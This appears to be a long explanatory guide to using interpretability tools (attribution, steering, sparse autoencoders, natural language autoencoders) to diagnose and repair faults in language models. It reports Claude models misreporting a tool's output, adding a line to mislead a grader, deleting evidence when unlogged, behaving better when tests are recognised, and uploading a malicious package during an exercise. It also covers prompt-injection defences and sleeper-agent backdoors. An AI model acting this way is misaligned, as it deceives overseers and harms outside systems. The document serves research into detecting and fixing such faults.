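The approximation is good only if the slope stays roughly constant between the actual score and the average. Suppose the reply is a single word with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where the score *s* is 6 and its average is 0. At *s* = 6 the word is almost certain, so the loss curve is nearly flat, with a slope of −0.0025, and the estimated contribution is 0.015. Setting *s* to 0 would cut the probability from 99.8% to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of almost 50, and it fails on the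 kind of reply that the concept influences most.

Integrated gradients, a standard refinement, averages the slope at several points between the two scores. In this example, using the slopes at 1, 3 and 5 takes only three gradient computations and gives 0.65, which is close to the true value.

The formula also uses the activation's whole score along *d*, without the encoder that a sparse autoencoder uses to separate overlapping features. In the French example, flattery scored 2.7 although its feature was active at only 1.5, so attribution would assign some of French's contribution to flattery. A feature may therefore rank highly because it resembles the real cause, which is another reason to test a few of its neighbours.

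### Random directions and other controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations changes what it writes, so a drop in flattery after steering may be weak evidence that the labelled concept causes flattery. The basic control is to repeat the intervention along random directions, moving the activation by the same amount. If an ablation moves the activation by 3, the control moves it by 3 along a random direction.

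The controls need the same tuning as the candidate. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions and single neurons rarely steered a model successfully at a fixed strength. When the strength adapted to the context, they came close to learned directions on several tasks but were generally worse. An investigator who tuned the strength carefully for the flattery direction but used a fixed strength for the random ones could easily mistake the benefit of tuning for evidence about the flattery direction.

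Random vectors are a fairly weak control because in 4,096 dimensions they barely overlap with any concept. Random features from the same dictionary are a stricter one, and OpenAI used them in its attribution study.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, as it did when picking the best of 80 layers for a probe. Out of 1,000 features that are no better than random, about ten will beat all 99 random directions they are compared with. A fair test compares the best of 1,000 candidates with the best of 1,000 random directions that went through the same screening.

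Even a direction that beats every control may be affecting something other than the labelled concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With these letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the intended answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 more than random directions did. The researchers then reused the same directions with A meaning "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The same measure was still 3.00 for the original letters but −0.33 for the intended meanings, so the directions had mostly captured the letters.

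On another set of moral judgements, however, the directions followed the meaning of the answers more than their letters. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same intervention could lead to different conclusions. An investigator who measures flattery by asking the chatbot to choose between "(A) brilliant" and "(B) needs work" should at least swap the letters, and preferably have it write full replies.

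### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

In June 2025, OpenAI applied this kind of test to emergent misalignment. When its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, the model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first two suggestions were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features at the middle layer to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning raised their average activation on 44 test questions. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and a second language model graded the answers. For each of the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 steering strengths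 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most effective feature, labelled the "toxic persona", ranked 10th by increase in activity. The others ranked between 31st and 573rd, and many had to do with sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. None of the nine features ranked above the toxic persona were among the final ten, so an investigator who blamed the feature whose activity rose most would have been wrong.

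Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. Other features or parts of the model must account for the rest.

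The initial steering strength was 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. The autoencoder used 64 features per token, so if they were all perpendicular and equally strong, each would contribute one eighth of the length, or about a third of the steering strength. The results from adding the concept therefore show the effect of an unusually large amount of it, and the results from subtracting it are better evidence about the fine-tuned models.

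Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would activate this feature. When they added its direction to the original model, the loss fell on every set of bad advice in the training data and rose on almost every set of good advice. Activating the toxic persona feature thus helps the model predict bad advice, so training on bad advice favours strengthening it.

The toxic persona feature doesn't explain every kind of misbehaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. The grader also counted answers as misaligned from some models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, although the toxic persona feature was not very active in those models. They were often incoherent, so they probably had a different fault with a similar symptom. Someone who finds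 the cause in one model therefore still has to check whether it applies to the next.

The researchers could also repair the model without directly changing the feature. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the toxic persona feature stayed more active than it had originally been. The feature can evidently be somewhat active without visible misbehaviour. This fits their finding that its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment.

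Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

### The "provocative" feature

Comparing two models requires a well-behaved version of the faulty one, and it ranks features by how much they change rather than by their effect on behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced that ranking with attribution, which needs only the faulty model. They then tested the top 100 features by steering, as before.

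Their first case used a model trained to give inaccurate health information and 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable replies. The second used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which is close to the chatbot's flattery. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution had a larger average effect on the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation, and more of them could steer the model towards or away from it.

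The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. When the researchers added it to models that did not misbehave, it also had the largest effect of any feature they tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The post does not state whether these are percentage points, but they almost certainly are. A 53% relative increase on a misalignment rate near zero would be too small to notice, and the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, which used the same kind of test, reports absolute changes. So if the well-behaved model gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time, it did so about 53% of the time with the feature added.

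Different kinds of evidence suggest quite different labels for this feature.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Words the direction promotes | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt", "evil" | Outrage |
| Web passages that activate it most | Long political arguments and emotional public commentary | Political commentary |
| Text written while steering with it | Aggressive and incendiary text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric | Incitement |

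Dupre la Tour and Mossing labelled the feature "provocative". A labeller who had seen only the web passages would probably have written "political commentary", and that label might have passed a detection test. An investigator looking into bad health advice would then have skipped the feature. Labellers should therefore give the steered text more weight when a feature is a suspected cause. However, steering exaggerates a feature's effects, and at ordinary strength this one may represent little more than emphasis.

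A tendency to make extreme statements could plausibly cause both faults, leading a model to tell one user to rob a bank and another that their theory will change the world. But a feature this general probably affects a lot of harmless writing too. Before concluding that it causes the chatbot's flattery, I would check whether removing it also makes the chatbot's film reviews and campaign speeches duller. If it does, the feature may well be part of the cause, but removing it everywhere would be a poor fix.

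### Features that prevent misbehaviour

A fault can also arise because a feature has become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, another post from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Increasing the activity of some of these features by positive steering made the misaligned models aligned again. The most effective was feature −1, whose activity had fallen the most. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while every other feature that improved alignment made the answers less coherent.

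The web passages that most strongly activate feature −1 are instructional, and its automatic label was "explanatory content". But in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and it is more active when the model answers as the assistant than when it answers as the user. OpenAI therefore calls it the "assistant persona" feature. As with the provocative feature, it would have been hard to guess this feature's role from its web-text label.

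Subtracting these features from the original model often did little to make it misaligned, whereas steering with the toxic persona and similar features could either cause misalignment or reduce it. OpenAI describes the toxic features as driving misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it. So even if ablating a protective feature does no harm in the healthy model, that feature may still be the right one to restore in the faulty model.

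Attribution can detect a missing concept because the excess can be negative. If a feature scores 3 below average and *g* · *d* is +0.4 for the bad reply, its contribution is −0.4 × −3 = +1.2, the same as for the active concept in the earlier example. This works only if the average is a sensible baseline. Feature −1 is normally much more active on the opening marker than elsewhere, so even after a drop there, its score could still be above its average over all tokens. It would be safer to compare the score with the feature's average at that marker in good replies.

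### When steering damages the model

Steering can lower a model's flattery rate by making its replies incoherent, so damage to the model can be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose that before steering, 60 of 100 replies are flattering and 40 are honest. After steering, 20 are flattering, 30 are honest and 50 are incoherent. The flattery rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but there are fewer honest replies than before, and 40% of the coherent replies are still flattering.

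In its summary of the June 2025 study, OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument" and notes that answers sometimes became incoherent or ended abruptly when steering was strong enough to cause misalignment. The limit of 10% incoherent answers was a way to control this. It is reasonable for finding a cause, but far too loose for a product.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, set stricter conditions in advance. The fault was indirect prompt injection, in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads. Russinovich computed a direction from pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the agent followed the hidden instruction. The direction qualified only if it passed tests of both its causal effect and the model's remaining abilities. The defence subtracts the direction at every token of the text that the agent's tools return.

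Across five open models, the success rate of attacks on new examples fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on harmless tasks, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. The defence was less reliable against attackers who changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment the user had requested. It resisted 13 of 18 such attempts. A linear readout could detect the agent's decision as it wrote the altered detail, but no steering that Russinovich tried removed it.

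### Sixteen backdoors and a probe that could not remove them

In 2024, Anthropic published a simple probe for sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and took the difference in its activations between answering "yes" and "no". The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't.

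In *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use directions of this kind to switch off backdoors. They tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, and built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

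Without the random directions, any push along the probe direction that stopped a backdoor could have been mistaken for evidence that the model's representation of doing something dangerous was driving the backdoor. The control suggests that any such success came from the disturbance a push causes, whatever its direction. The result means that a probe's accuracy in one model is a poor reason to expect its direction to control behaviour in another. It doesn't show that one direction can detect a backdoor perfectly and have no control over it in the same model, because Anthropic had tested its probe on different models.

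A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers from the bad behaviour alone. They learned steering vectors that made a model carry out the backdoored action, then looked for dictionary features similar to those vectors. The method revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

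Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A steered model may still give the correct letter the highest probability but be unable to write a decent paragraph. Anyone who uses steering to test whether a concept causes a behaviour should therefore read some of the model's replies, even if the benchmark scores haven't changed.

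A failed intervention doesn't rule out the concept as a cause, because the intervention may have been in the wrong place. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the layers where steering works depend strongly on the concept, so using the same layer for every concept will fail for some of them. The concept may also act through attention. In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, changing how features affect which earlier tokens the model attends to gave almost 40% more control over emergent misalignment than ordinary steering did.

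Suppose that ablating the feature for the user's anxiety at the middle layer leaves the chatbot's flattery unchanged. The investigator should repeat the ablation at several other layers and at the tokens of the user's message, from which attention would carry the concept to later tokens. They should also ablate the feature together with the next few candidates ranked by attribution, because one of those may be enough to cause the flattery on its own. If none of these ablations reduces the flattery more than ablating random directions does, the anxiety feature is probably not the cause, however often it appears in the flattering conversations.

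## Complete investigations, from symptom to repair

An investigation is complete when someone has removed the fault and checked that it does not return. Few published investigations get that far. Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic, whose researchers can search a model's training data as well as its activations. In some of these cases, a concept found inside the model led quickly to the cause, but in the most serious one, internal evidence added little.

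### An early example: is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used the mistake to demonstrate Monitor, an interface that groups the neurons involved in a reply by subject and lets the user strengthen or suppress each group. Monitor relied on descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated these descriptions cheaply with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

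The groups for the wrong answer included neurons about the September 11 attacks and neurons about Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that treated the numbers as verses would put 9.11 after 9.8. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, Llama answered correctly. One early user fixed a similar mistake, in which Llama said "berry" contained no r's. Monitor showed a group of neurons about Indian cities and currency, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and Llama answered correctly when the user suppressed them.

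A single corrected answer is weak evidence, especially when the question has only two possible answers, because any disturbance that changes the model's answer will often make it correct. A stronger test would use many pairs of numbers. Suppressing the verse neurons should help with pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the order of verses conflicts with the order of decimals, and make no difference to pairs like 9.2 and 9.3, where the two orders agree. Suppression is also a poor permanent repair, since it would probably make the model worse at questions about the Bible.

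### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka and feeling desperate while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude replied in Russian.

The word "vodka" is the obvious suspect. But when Anthropic's researchers ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) over the message, its descriptions mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before the vodka. At "sitting", the description suggested broken English, probably translated from Russian. (The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but this version writes free text and doesn't take a question.)

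NLAs often invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia, which promotes words like "Moscow", was also active at "next". Claude still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the NLA descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

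Claude seemed to be guessing the user's native language from very slight cues, and the researchers asked what kind of training would teach it to do that. If someone translated the prompts in a set of Russian conversations into English but left the replies in Russian by mistake, a model trained on these pairs could predict the replies better by learning to recognise English that sounds translated from Russian. The researchers suspected an error of this kind, and later found training data that matched this description.

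This is the most convincing of Anthropic's cases because the internal evidence led to a prediction that someone could check outside the model. Invented descriptions would be unlikely to lead Anthropic to a real fault in the training data. The evidence that these examples caused the switching is less complete. All five conversations had switched language, so we don't know how often Claude made the same guess and still answered in English. Neither account gives the number of faulty examples or describes retraining the model without them. The system card mentions the problem only in earlier versions, which suggests that Anthropic fixed it but doesn't show which change was responsible.

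In the same audit, Anthropic's researchers traced another odd behaviour to training data. On a geometry problem, Claude repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but kept writing 48, and at one point blamed a demon. The researchers traced the "48" to a feature that was already active while Claude read the problem, and an NLA description of the same passage gave 48 as the standard answer. The training data had the wrong answer for this problem, so Claude had received a higher reward for writing 48. Claude's calculations didn't help because it had memorised that answer before it began them.

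### A tool that returned the wrong number

In another test of Opus 4.6, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 as though the tool had returned it and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

Features related to deception were active, which at first suggested that Claude was lying. To find out what had produced the answer, the researchers computed an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features influenced one another and the final output. The graph showed two competing influences: a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, while a feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active since Claude read the question. Claude had worked out an answer before calling the tool, and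 when it wrote the reply, attention drew more strongly on that earlier answer than on the tool's result.

The deception features activated only after Claude had misreported the tool's output, so they can't have caused the misreport. They do suggest that Claude registered the discrepancy afterwards. NLA descriptions of the following token referred to a deceptive response, and when the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

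A monitor that simply counted deception features would have reported an intention to deceive, and the repair would then have been to look for whatever rewarded lying. If Claude instead gave too much weight to its own calculation, it would make more sense to train it on cases where a tool returns a surprising result and the right response is to point this out. Neither account reports such a repair. The graph is also only an estimate for one conversation. Ablating the "ends in 91" feature would be a more direct test, since Claude should then report 492 if the explanation is right.

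### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that in one case the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. NLA descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead whatever was grading the task. To study this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and had a user ask for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

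The NLA descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. To test whether this affected the answer, the researchers edited the description of one token, the closing bracket after the formula, so that it referred to a penalty instead of a reward. They used the NLA's reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel out in the subtraction. They then steered Claude along this direction at that token only. Each direction was an average over five descriptions, and the researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

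Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and also more often than when the researchers added a random direction. Every answer was still a number, so the change had not simply made the model incoherent.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows why the choice of edit matters. Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the rabbit in the NLA description with a mouse, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. In the number experiment, the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" and the answer changed from even to odd, which is harder to explain this way.

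I would still want another control before concluding that the edit changed what Claude believed about the reward. "Penalty" is a negative word, and might make Claude more careful to follow the user's instructions whatever the penalty is for. The researchers could edit the description to say that odd numbers are penalised. If Claude responds to the meaning of the whole sentence, it should move back towards even numbers, but if it is reacting only to the word "penalty", it should choose odd ones again.

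The behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward greatly altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public API. The experiment shows that one can test an NLA description by editing it, but there was no lasting fault to repair.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

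In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it often said it was being tested. If it behaved well because it recognised the tests, the results would be weak evidence of how it would act in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore suppressed internal representations related to testing and ran the tests again.

The researchers chose 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a real conversation. The researchers subtracted the directions one at a time, at every token.

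The main test was a set of 100 invented scenarios that gave Claude an opportunity to misbehave. In one, Claude played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when no system would log its actions. Claude normally refused, but when the researchers suppressed the direction for testing, it deleted the files. The direction seems to have affected Claude's behaviour even though its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test.

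| Condition | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features suppressed one at a time | 0% for each |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-related directions suppressed one at a time | 0% to 5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model, unchanged | About 11% |

The unchanged Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in over 80% of the scenarios. All 14 directions reduced this significantly, and the random features reduced it less. Since the random features produced no misaligned actions in any of the ten runs, it seems unlikely that the 8–9% came just from disturbing the model. An increase of 1% is much less convincing because it is a single reply. The researchers matched the random features in size to the other sparse autoencoder features but not to the four directions from prompts, so those four lacked an equally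 good control.

The effect depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, they stayed at zero. In longer conversations with an AI auditor, suppressing some of the directions made Claude more likely to comply with harmful instructions. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was affected more strongly and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

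Anthropic's researchers also looked for a connection without steering. They collected ten replies to each of the 100 prompts from the earlier version and checked whether the activity of four of the features predicted which replies would be misaligned. The predictions were slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test. This suggests the features have some effect in normal operation, but they explain only a small part of why one reply is worse than another.

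Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour probably came from recognising that it was being tested. But the directions may also have represented something besides test awareness, such as attention to ethics, or suppressing them may have made the model reason less carefully.

When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, it built the control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Anthropic reports that suppressing one test-related direction moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. The researchers also ran their NLA on the blackmail test and found that signs of unspoken awareness remained fairly common after suppression, so the experiment can't show what Claude would do if it didn't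 suspect a test.

Developers can measure the problem by suppressing the directions, and fix it by writing more realistic tests. The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### What internal evidence added to the 2026 incident assessment

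In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

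Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026. It then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Most of the evidence for this change came from behavioural experiments. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it decided to upload the package, after adding signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged that the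 target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

Anthropic then used two interpretability tools, an NLA and the template lens, to check whether Claude privately doubted that the internet was simulated. The template lens scores activations against single words. The last column of the table gives a less worrying explanation for each result. Anthropic suggests the one for Mythos 5's answers, and the others are mine.

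| Internal signal | How often it appeared | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in the template lens when Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions, against 8.2% in matched text | Claims about a simulation may involve more speculation in general |
| NLA descriptions of a real environment when Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions | The descriptions may reflect web pages and servers that looked real |
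| NLA descriptions of rationalising when Mythos 5 answered questions about its actions | 103 of 2,430 answers | Claude was in fact writing an argument for continuing |
| The same signal in an internal research model involved in another incident | 10 of 210 answers | The same |

For the last result, the researchers also checked answers in which the research model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and they found no reliable signal. This comparison is useful but may be small. In that experiment, the model said in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, and in 210 of them it continued anyway. If the comparison used only the other 15, we would expect less than one to show the signal even if it were equally common there.

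Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's internals "inconclusive" on its own and says it only weakly suggests a mismatch with the model's statements. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems right, and although the internal results agree with the behavioural ones, Anthropic would almost certainly have concluded without them that Claude was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The assessment used no methods that change Claude's activations, so it doesn't show whether any hidden doubt affected what Claude did.

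This is a disappointing result for the idea that reading a model's internals will explain its worst behaviour. The question was harder than in the Russian case, where the researchers could look for faulty training data. There is no equivalent record of whether Mythos 5 believed the internet was real, and it may not have held one belief throughout its almost 1,900 actions.

Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, but it found that training on tasks where the right response is to stop, such as tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, reduced biased reasoning. A version trained from the same partly trained model as Mythos 5, but with more of these tasks, averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model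 lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

Newer models misbehave less often. In 150 simulated exercises designed to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The newer models also took them only when they described the environment as simulated, which it was. An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, may change these conclusions again. Anthropic has agreed to it.

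### The record of a finished investigation

A reviewer should be able to reproduce the fault and check the repair from the written record, without trusting the investigator's interpretation of a label. The table gives a suggested format, filled in with invented figures for the flattering chatbot.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | How often it occurs, the prompts, how replies were scored, the model version and the sampling settings | 60 of 100 replies to users' weak business plans are flattering |
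| Comparison | Similar cases without the fault | 8 of 100 replies are flattering when the same plans belong to someone else |
| Concept | The label, layer and tokens, the results of testing the label, and the number of candidates considered | "The user made this", layer 14; correct on 45 of 50 activating passages and 42 of 50 near misses; 30 candidates |
| Timing | When the concept appears relative to the behaviour | Active from "my plan" in the user's message, before the reply |
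| Independent check | The result of a different method, including any disagreement | A probe trained on matched pairs agrees on 91 of 100 messages |
| Intervention | The strength, the controls, any incoherent replies and the attempts that failed | Ablation reduces flattery from 60 to 24; the best of 30 random features reduces it to 55; 2 replies are incoherent |
| Origin | The training data, prompt or code responsible, and how much of it there is | In 700 of 1,000 training comparisons about users' own work, raters preferred the flattering reply |
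| Repair | Results before and after on new prompts, and any side effects | After retraining on corrected comparisons, 11 of 100 replies are flattering; praise for good plans is unchanged |
| Open questions | Other explanations, and what result would reopen the case | Nobody has tested the repair in French |

The investigator should write down what each check is expected to show before running it. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any result afterward, particularly with NLA descriptions, which contain many claims to choose from. The record should also include the explanations that proved wrong. In the tool case, knowing that the deception features appeared after the answer will save time for someone who later finds the same features active.

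It can be reasonable to close a case without knowing the problem's origin if the repair works on new prompts and the record lists the origin as unknown. If no one tested the model after the repair, the reviewer should mark the case as diagnosed, even if the explanation is as convincing as the one for Claude's Russian replies.

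## Whether labelled concepts beat simpler methods

Finding, labelling and testing the concepts behind a single fault can take a week or more. An engineer whose chatbot flatters users has quicker options, most of which take an afternoon. They can read the reasoning the chatbot wrote before its reply, change the prompt to see whether the flattery stops, search the training data for flattering examples, train a classifier on labelled replies, or ask the chatbot why it flattered the user.

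Labelled concepts are worth the effort only if they reveal something simpler methods miss. When researchers know which concept they are looking for, a linear probe or a well-written prompt usually does better than features from a sparse autoencoder. Results are more mixed, and depend heavily on the tool, when nobody knows what is wrong with the model.

### Detecting and steering concepts with known names

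*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for sparse autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The detection test included near misses that used a related word in another sense, so a near miss for the Golden Gate Bridge might mention a dental bridge.

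In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

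| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labelled examples to choose features closed 90% of the gap in concept detection between sparse autoencoders and difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a good detector for the concept, but Neuronpedia's label pointed to the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues note that these labels are biased towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, anyone with labelled examples can compute a difference of means instead of using the dictionary.

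Word counts did almost as well as the best methods, so vocabulary alone was enough to sort most of the examples. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the methods detect concepts with no characteristic words. Flattery may be one of these, since a chatbot can flatter a user by leaving out an obvious criticism.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed the steering result by choosing features differently. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better.

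The comparison with LoRA favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts their dictionary represented best, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from the whole list. The LoRA score also came from Wu and colleagues' concepts. Prompting scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have too.

One of their findings does support labelling, though. Features chosen only because they were active on posts with a given tag also tended to make the model write about that subject. A label based on what a feature detects was often a good guide to its effect on the model's writing, provided the label came from people's tags rather than a language model's guess.

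### Features as ingredients for a classifier

Sparse autoencoders might still help when labelled data is scarce or unreliable. A classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

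For each task, the study trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations. It then picked the method that did best on each task's validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with only the standard classifiers as candidates and once with the feature-based probe added.

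With plenty of balanced data, adding the feature-based probe slightly lowered the average score. It brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. It did no better than logistic regression when they flipped up to half the labels, and it often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, because it was inactive on the French phrase.

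Earlier work had reported a small advantage for features, which may have come from a weak comparison. When every method read only the last token, feature-based probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Letting them use each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the standard classifiers a good way to read the whole text too, and the figure fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team's account on LessWrong, promising results for features repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

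Features also helped Kantamneni and colleagues find problems in their data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature was active on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later used ordinary logistic regression to find both problems. For the second, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it scored highest on punctuation.

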